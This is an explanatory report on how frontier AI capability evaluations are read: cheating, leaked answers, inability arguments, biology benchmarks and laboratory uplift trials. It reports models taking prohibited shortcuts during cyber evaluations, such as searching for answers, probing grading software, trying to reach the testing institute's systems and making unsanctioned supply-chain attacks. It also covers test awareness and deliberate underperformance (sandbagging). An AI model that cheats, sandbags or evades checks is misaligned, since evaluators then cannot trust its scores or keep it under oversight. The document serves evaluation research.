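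If evaluators suspect that answers have leaked, they can write new tasks and see whether the model still succeeds. For example, when Astra scored 100% on a public exploit benchmark, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in case the model had seen the original answers. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

New tasks do not prevent cheating, because a model can take a forbidden shortcut on a problem it has never seen. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal in a way the task should not permit, by using an out-of-scope or prohibited action. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for the answer. The institute does not assume that a model that cheats intends to deceive anyone.

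AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It used another AI model to flag violations in the record of each run, and checked this monitor against examples that staff had identified by hand. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each of five models. All five tried to cheat in some runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That is about 67 runs. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss violations.

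These figures cover all attempts, but most of the concern is about attempts that succeed unnoticed. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as the institute knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. Asking the models is a poor substitute for reading transcripts, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

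Other evaluators also review transcripts, which can help correct scores that are too high or too low. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, which can inflate a score. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools, both of which can make a model look weaker than it is.

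Sometimes the correction does not produce a usable estimate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, this time at a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). Counting every cheating attempt as a failure gave 11.3 hours, and counting them all as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

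Evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra cheats is mixed. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation and added a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. But in September AISI found that, in its own simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model that behaves well on one test may still misbehave on another, so it is worth reading the transcripts of both.

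In cyber tests, a shortcut can be evidence of danger. A model that breaks into the grading software hasn't shown the skill being tested, but it may have shown a different hacking skill. In one AISI evaluation, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

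### How far should a pass change the estimate?

Evaluators can use Bayes' rule to combine a test result with what they believed beforehand. The figures in this example do not describe any real model or test.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous skill. A model with the skill would pass their test 90% of the time. A model without it would pass 20% of the time, because of leaked answers, undetected cheating or tasks that are too easy. If the model passes, the probability that it has the skill is:

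(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09 ÷ 0.27 = 33%

Now suppose the evaluators write fresh tasks and check every transcript, which cuts the rate of false passes to 5%:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 ÷ 0.135 = 67%

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the skill, and 90 of those pass either test. With the weaker test, 180 models without the skill also pass, so only a third of the models that pass have the skill. With the better test, only 45 models without the skill pass, and the share rises to two thirds.

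A 33% probability is too low to conclude that the model has the skill and much too high to rule it out. OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra in early August 2026.

In this example, better elicitation would barely clarify the result. If every model with the skill passed the weaker test, instead of 90% of them, the probability would rise only from 33% to 36%. Once a model has passed, reducing false passes would help far more.

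A second test can also help. If the model passed another test with the same error rates, the probability would rise from 33% to 69%, provided the two tests could go wrong only for unrelated reasons. If both used tasks from the same leaked source, a second pass would add very little. Agreement between AISI and Irregular is valuable because each built its own tasks.

The answer also depends on the starting probability. If the evaluators had started at 1%, a pass on the weaker test would have raised the probability to only about 4%, and they might reasonably have dismissed the pass as a false alarm. But evaluators usually base the starting probability on forecasts from earlier models. If those forecasts were too low, evaluators will be too quick to dismiss a result that should have led them to raise those forecasts.

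### What a surprise means for the next forecast

After evaluators confirm that a model has an unexpected ability, they still have to explain why their method failed to predict it, because they would usually use the same method for the next model.

AISI's cyber forecasts show the problem. The institute estimates how long each of its narrow cyber tasks would take an expert, and it has timed people on more than a third of them. It uses these times to track the best models' 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

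AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. The February estimate had looked solid because leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. These checks showed that the trend fitted past models well, but not that future models would follow it. AISI cautioned that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

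The institute could not tell exactly how far the two models had exceeded the trend, because both were near the top of what its test could measure. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

The token limit also affected the trend. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older models do, so a low limit makes progress look slower. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Progress that appears to take eight months at the lower limit would take about five at the higher one.

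After a surprise like this, the next forecast should be higher and less certain. A forecaster who trusted the doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months would expect the horizon to grow between 5.3 and 7.6 times in a year. One who now considered anything from 3 to 8 months plausible would expect it to grow between 2.8 and 16 times. This wider range is again only illustrative, but it shows that modest doubt about a doubling time leads to large doubt about next year's models.

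A single surprise can also be bad luck. Results should fall outside a well-made 90% forecast one time in ten, and AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. But luck is a less convincing explanation because the errors have all been in the same direction. The estimated doubling time fell, new models did better than the revised estimate predicted, larger budgets made recent progress look faster still, and then Zero Energy was beaten much sooner than its builders expected.

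The cause of the surprise determines what needs correcting. If the test's answers leaked, the forecast may have been right and the test needs replacing. If earlier tests drew out too little of the models' capability, the old data points are too low, and evaluators have to retest the old models and recalculate the trend. If the model really is more capable than forecast, evaluators can keep the old measurements, but they were wrong to assume that progress would continue at the same rate.

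When a test stops giving reliable results, evaluators may have little evidence except the long-term capability trend. METR relied partly on that trend, and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This was reasonable given the evidence METR had. But a trend is least reliable when a model makes an unusual jump, so it is weak evidence that no jump has occurred.

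Companies rely on forecasts to decide how often to test. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual plan: evaluators look for weaker warning-sign skills and assume there will be time to respond before the dangerous ones appear. The plan fails if the gap is shorter than expected or if both kinds of skill appear together. Ability can also change between versions of the same model. AISI had tested one version of Mythos Preview when it received a newer one. The newer version became the first model to complete a second AISI range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Greater uncertainty is a reason to test more often and to have stronger safeguards ready before a test shows they are needed.

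There may be little time to respond to such a finding. In July 2026, the UK AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap persists, an open-weight model with the same unexpected ability could be available to download within a year, without safeguards that its developer can enforce.

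### Attackers do not change when a test result does

A surprising score can change the estimate of how much a model would help an attacker, but not the estimate of how many people will attempt an attack or what they want to do.

Criminals may not use a capability that AI models already have. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, written in September, two weeks after OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, security writer Sanabria (2026) said he had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws, although AI models could now find them. His best guess was that opportunistic criminals don't need new flaws because they still make enough money from ones that are years old. This is one practitioner's impression, and he invited readers to correct it. He also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to carry out a whole attack for them.

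## When can a low score rule out a threat?

Companies also use capability evaluations to argue that a model is too weak to cause a particular kind of harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The claim is that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards, so the argument does not depend on filters working or on the model behaving well.

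Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out. OpenAI can no longer make one for Astra in cybersecurity, because the model has reached Critical there. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but still argues that it is not capable enough to be Critical, and that conclusion depends on low scores.

### The four premises

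An inability argument can be set out like this:

1. The dangerous act requires skill S.
2. Test T would reveal skill S in any model that has it.
3. The evaluators drew out the model's full ability.
4. The model failed test T.

If all four premises are true, the model lacks S and cannot perform the act, so critics have to dispute a premise. Evaluators can observe the model's failure directly, but they need other evidence for the remaining premises.

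A low score on a skill may not rule out a threat, because an attacker may have another way to reach the same goal, or may already have the skill and want help with something else. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest attacks that could cause serious harm. If a model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works less well if some tasks that are hard for people are easy for the model. It also cannot cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch for those after release.

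A low score can rule out a threat only if the test would reveal the skill. Goemans and colleagues give a cyber example in which evaluators measure how well people at different skill levels do with only an internet search, then check whether the model can raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. Scoring skills separately can also miss what a model can do when it combines them.

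**Did the evaluators draw out the model's full ability?** Even a fair score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so an inability argument needs evidence that better elicitation would not have changed the result. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. A few good prompts may be enough to represent a novice, but representing a state requires strong tools and fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task). Even then, a state may have private training data that evaluators cannot match. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds to allow for this, although Anthropic has dropped its fixed safety margin.

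Refusals alone can put a model's score below a threshold it might otherwise pass. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% level that OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, Astra would probably have scored somewhere between the two, so the raw score could not show that it lacked the capability.

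Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities instead. If evaluators were 90% confident in each of the three disputed premises, and the premises were independent, the chance that all three were true would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. If one of them were false, the model might still be harmless, but evaluators could no longer conclude that from the test.

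### Why failing is more informative than passing

Luca Righetti wrote in a 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but nobody can yet tell whether a model that passes is dangerous. An attacker needs many skills, so lacking one essential skill can be enough to stop them, but an attacker who has that skill may still lack the others.

At the time, leading models matched biology PhD students on a hard set of questions from the UK institute, but did much worse than PhD researchers at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Righetti thought the protocol result would reassure a company that wanted to release its model. But a later model that passed the protocol test might still be little use to a beginner who didn't know what to ask or couldn't carry out its advice.

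The made-up example from the previous section shows the asymmetry in numbers. With a 10% starting probability, and a test that 90% of models with the skill and 20% of those without it would pass, a pass raised the probability to 33%. A fail lowers it to:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.01 ÷ 0.73 = 1.4%

With poor elicitation, perhaps only half of the models that have the skill would pass. A model that failed would then have a 6.5% chance of having the skill, more than four times the earlier 1.4%. Reducing false passes from 20% to 5% would only lower the 1.4% to 1.2%. Evaluators therefore learn most by improving elicitation after a low score, and by checking for leaks and cheating after a high one.

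Righetti's asymmetry also depends on the test being easier than the dangerous act. Someone who fails an advanced driving test can often still drive. Similarly, if a company replaces an easy test with one that is harder than the dangerous act, a low score no longer offers much reassurance.

Companies have usually made their tests harder as models pass the old ones. Righetti worried that models would match experts on every available test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures such as a pause. He wanted evaluators to instead begin by designing a test convincing enough to justify such measures. His "gold standard" was a large randomised trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. He suggested giving each participant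 $50,000 and about three months.

He also wanted people to agree in advance on what result would justify action, though he accepted that they might still argue about who counts as a non-expert or whether a 5% success rate is alarming. If most of the control group succeeded without AI, the danger would be real but the model would add little to it.

Much of Righetti's forecast has come true for OpenAI's four High-level biology tests. Astra passed three of them once OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI thinks two of those three may now be too easy to be useful. OpenAI still lacked proof that Astra could help a novice make a weapon, and said further laboratory trials might change its conclusion, but it treated the model as High as a precaution. It avoided part of the problem Righetti described by requiring stronger safeguards without waiting for a conclusive test. However, those safeguards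 are much less disruptive than a pause, and a company might demand stronger evidence before it stopped development.

Astra failed the fourth test, which covered errors in published protocols, with an adjusted score of 45% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI did not take this one failure as proof that the model was below High. A novice might not need that skill, or might get enough help from the model's other three skills.

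### Four biology tests for the Critical level

In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, because the model fell short on all four tests of biological design. Three of the tests were new and used unpublished laboratory results, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

In each test, the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already run. OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of the model, and the table gives the better of the two scores.

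| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Laboratory measurements of cell entry, using proteins from bat coronaviruses | 0.75 | 0.45 |
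| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | Which mutations will appear next as a virus of bacteria evolves | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The four scores are on different scales. The AAV score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. The SHP2 score is an average R², so Astra's predictions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the results on average. The coronavirus test has a composite score.

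The co-evolution score measures how little probability the model gave to the mutations that later appeared. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is common, the gap of 3.18 between Astra and the threshold means that a model at the threshold would have given those mutations about 24 times as much probability as Astra did.

These results are good evidence that Astra is weak at the tested predictions, but their connection with dangerous work is less certain. OpenAI says the AAV and SHP2 skills could reduce trial and error in the laboratory, which implies that a team could make up for poor predictions with more experiments. The tests also average over many predictions, while a team might need only a few to be right.

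For SHP2, OpenAI answers that the model gets the measurements for about half of the protein variants and has to predict the rest, which is a narrower problem than designing something new. A model that struggles with the narrow problem may well struggle with the open-ended one. This argument again relies on Righetti's asymmetry, and it is convincing only if the two problems need the same skill.

All four tests concern design, but OpenAI names creative ideation as another important bottleneck, and the definition of Critical includes automating the entire engineering process. OpenAI plans to cover more routes to harm and expects to change the tests and the thresholds.

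### How much can a near miss show?

OpenAI based the thresholds for most of its High-level tests on human performance. For example, 36 virologists answered questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, and OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score that beat 80% of them.

The Critical thresholds depend more on judgement. To set them for the three new tests, OpenAI held several rounds of internal discussion and surveyed 14 outside experts. For co-evolution, it also used a statistical baseline built from the mutations that tended to recur in other runs of the experiment. It based the AAV threshold on guidance from internal and external experts. OpenAI says setting thresholds for the new tests is difficult, and calls all four thresholds preliminary.

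A small survey leaves room for error even if every expert answers carefully. Suppose the answers of 14 experts had a standard deviation of 0.15, a figure chosen only for illustration. The standard error of their average would be:

0.15 ÷ √14 = 0.04

A 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.09 on either side of the average, so a threshold of 0.60 might have been anywhere from 0.51 to 0.69 with a different group of experts. Astra's SHP2 and coronavirus scores would still be clearly too low, but if the AAV threshold were equally uncertain, its AAV score of 0.528 would no longer be clearly too low.

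More experts would narrow this interval, but they could all be wrong about how a score relates to danger. Nobody has shown that a model becomes much more useful to a weapons team as its score rises from 0.528 to 0.600. On its own, a score just below or just above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of safety or danger.

Taken together, the scores make a stronger case for OpenAI's conclusion. Astra missed the other three thresholds by a wide margin. It did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529 on AAV packaging, and improved only from 0.43 to 0.45 on coronavirus cell entry. The clearest gain was on SHP2, from 0.30 to 0.40, and two more gains of that size would reach the threshold.

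Other tests showed more progress. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured how well models could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another task, two versions of Astra were the first models SecureBio tested to produce designable proteins within the task's limits.

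These results matter because a model that predicts poorly on its own might build or run a specialist tool that predicts better. OpenAI provided software in its tests, including specialist biology models for the co-evolution task. But in the AAV test, Astra worked on ordinary processors, and a well-resourced team could give it far more computing power. OpenAI's conclusion would be stronger if it had shown that more computing power and better tools made little difference.

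### What went wrong with the retired tests

OpenAI replaced two older Critical-level tests that Astra had also failed. In one, the model was given five similar proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the evaluators did not tell the model this. Some interim versions inferred it from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true".

The leaked clue alone could have taken a model most of the way to the 30% threshold. If a model has to name exactly the right set from five proteins, there are 32 possible answers, including none at all, and a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. If the model knows that only one protein is correct, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time.

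A leak like this makes scores too high, so it does not directly weaken an argument that a model lacks a capability. Failing despite a clue is stronger evidence of inability than failing without one. But Astra's score of 0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is hard to interpret because even random guessing should sometimes produce a correct answer. Astra may have answered in a way that could never match the correct set, for instance by naming several proteins every time. If so, its score would be little evidence of what it knows about biology.

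In the other retired test, Astra designed DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to certain proteins. A model had to beat a free design program at least 90% of the time, and Astra did so 11% of the time. Other AI models scored the designs by predicting how well they would bind, and nobody checked the results in a laboratory. A model could therefore score well by copying the scoring models' mistakes, or score badly with a design that would have worked. OpenAI's new tests avoid this problem by using real measurements. The thresholds for both retired tests came partly from a survey of 20 experts, while OpenAI consulted 14 for the new tests.

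### Training gpt-oss to do harm

Fine-tuning is one of the most demanding ways to check whether evaluators have drawn out a model's full ability. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI fine-tuned private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

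"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who has machine learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology with access to the web. The released version's score could have been very misleading. On one set of written biology questions, it scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts.

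The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the rest. In SecureBio's tests, the two did about equally well. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below High too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

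This comparison avoids the need for a new threshold for every test, but any mistake in the rating of o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that a high score on their cyber tests would not guarantee High capability, while a low score was a strong sign that the model lacked key skills.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added at most a small amount of biological capability. They hadn't given the other models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

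The study is now more useful for its method than for its evidence about open-weight models, which have since narrowed the gap with closed models on cyber tasks. However, a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that one newer model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

Removing dangerous material from training data has not proved a dependable safeguard. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning.

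An inability argument for an open-weight model also has to hold for much longer, because the company cannot recall the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend a more cautious assessment that looks further ahead.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It weakens inability arguments because a model that recognises a test might score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that sandbagging could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

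Models now often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The results of those runs are not necessarily wrong, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway.

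Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect of test awareness on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, an omission that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises. The audits also examined the models' conduct rather than their skills, so they do not show that either model hid any skills.

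Models can also look less safe in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured moved the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

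Hsu and Arnesen studied safe behaviour, and their finding may not carry over to capability tests. If it does, a model's belief about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it has noticed the test. This might be a reason to prefer OpenAI's newer biology tests, which look much like ordinary scientific work, over questions that are obviously about weapons.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could underperform on purpose. OpenAI has since shown that Astra can do so when told to, with its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge falling from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance if the model tried to hide it.

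Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it underperforms by choice. But a drop of this size matters for scores close to a threshold. The same proportional drop would take an AAV score from 0.65, above OpenAI's threshold, to 0.53, below it, though there is no evidence that this happened.

Even a modest chance of deliberate underperformance makes a low score less reassuring. In the earlier example, a fail reduced the probability of a dangerous skill from 10% to 1.4%. If a model with the skill also had a 20% chance of hiding it, the probability after a fail would be 3.7%. More tests might not help much, because a model that hid the skill once would probably do so again. The possibility of hiding would not make a pass less convincing, since a model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks without cheating or a leaked answer.

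Fine-tuning offers some protection because, as Goemans and colleagues argue, a model would find it hard to keep underperforming while evaluators trained it on successful examples, unless its abilities had suddenly jumped. Training can still fail to bring out a skill if the examples are poor or the model does not apply what it learned to new problems. Goemans and colleagues also suggest tracking progress across a family of models, since an abrupt change would be a reason to investigate. Astra's AAV score is almost identical to its predecessor's. The simplest explanation is that Astra is no better at the task, but the scores would also match if the test could not detect an improvement.

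## Do biology test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory?

By mid-2025, leading AI models were outscoring virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, and beginners who used such models did far better at computer-based biology tasks than beginners with only the internet. But when researchers tested beginners in a real laboratory that summer, those with AI models were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than those without. Many experts had expected a bigger difference.

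### The written test

Taking the Virology Capabilities Test involves no laboratory work. For each question, a person or model has to pick out all the true statements from a list, with no credit for a partly right answer, so scores are low. Someone choosing at random from four statements would be right 1 time in 16, and less often with a longer list.

Virologists averaged 22.1%, even on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns that such a result does not show that anyone could carry out a whole experiment with the model's help.

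One reason is that the person who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong, described it in technical terms and selected the relevant facts. A beginner in a laboratory has to do all of this before a model can help.

The older tests are also less informative about newer models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, though recent models have improved on difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

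### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use this ability. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI models. The 57 beginners worked on questions and computer-based tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only ordinary internet resources.

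The study's main finding is that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without them. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which was above the expert average. Beginners with models also beat experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but experts did better on one about molecular biology (32.5% to 25.3%). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and beginners' scores on several tests rose as they spent longer with the models, so extra time may explain part of the beginners' lead.

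Only ten people, all from outside the sciences, took the written tests, each working sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and did the long coding tasks. The written results therefore come from many answers by few people, who may not be typical of beginners.

The models gave no measurable advantage on one long virology task, where beginners scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search for it. If they are right, much of the models' value on such tasks lies in finding the right source. But model refusals and a missing section of the instructions make this result harder to interpret.

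The best models often did better alone than the beginners using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice what beginners scored with help. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but most tried to check the answers and could not always tell which were right. When beginners with models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

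Overconfidence does little harm on a written test, but someone who trusts a wrong answer in a laboratory may spend days on an experiment before it fails, and still not know why.

### Writing a plan

Planning trials are closer to a real attempt than biology tests are, because participants have to connect many pieces of information. Early trials found little uplift from AI models. OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance. The think tank RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI models.

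Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found a much larger uplift. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio of these scores is the 2.53-fold uplift that fell short of Anthropic's 2.8-fold threshold.

The result was closer to the threshold than it appears from the two ratios. With a control score of 25%, participants would have reached the threshold by scoring 70%. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier trials of this kind as extremely small, with around 8 to 10 participants. If the control group had ten people, a score 25 points lower from one of them would have cut the group's average to 22.5% and raised the uplift to 2.8.

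Every plan in the trial also contained critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to stop it from working. A plan can get most of its steps right and still have no chance of working as written, so a score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. An attacker who found the mistakes might correct them, but a two-day writing exercise cannot show how often that would happen.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

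*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of AI help with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Luca Righetti, who had called for a large randomised trial in his 2024 essay, was one of the paper's senior authors.

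The trial recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked.

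The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make unlimited attempts during 39 four-hour sessions. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

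The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so, compared with five who had only the internet.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
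| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

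Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with AI models than in the group without. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further.

This is reasonable evidence that the models helped, but it does not show that they helped much, because a 96% probability of some benefit is compatible with a very small benefit. A misuser also cannot use a partly finished virus, although someone who reaches a later step may be more likely to finish eventually.

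### What nine completions can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so a little luck could have changed which group did better. If two more participants with access to models had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the control group's.

The ratio between the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with an AI model cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues got a somewhat more precise estimate by combining evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

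The trial had too few participants because its designers overestimated how many would finish. They assumed completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting events) predicted 12% and 27%, which were also far too high.

Given the control group's observed completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise completion to about 12%. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance of detecting it would require around 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as took part.

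Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers running safety studies should worry more about missing a real effect than about raising a false alarm. When a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether the effect is below a safety limit chosen in advance. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. The trial is good evidence against an average uplift of that size, since the top of its range was 2.62, but much weaker evidence against a twofold one.

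The study also measured the average beginner, and an attacker may be more able or more persistent. More than 5% of each group completed all three core tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% or 3% of each group would have managed both, so success was probably concentrated among the more capable participants. The study had too few of them to tell whether AI models help such people more than others.

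The control group's result is useful in itself because experts disagreed before the trial about how much beginners could do without AI. In a personal article for METR, where he works, Righetti counts this new baseline among the trial's main benefits. But the 6.6% is not the chance that a beginner could make a dangerous virus, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. The virus was also easier to produce than, for example, influenza.

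### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

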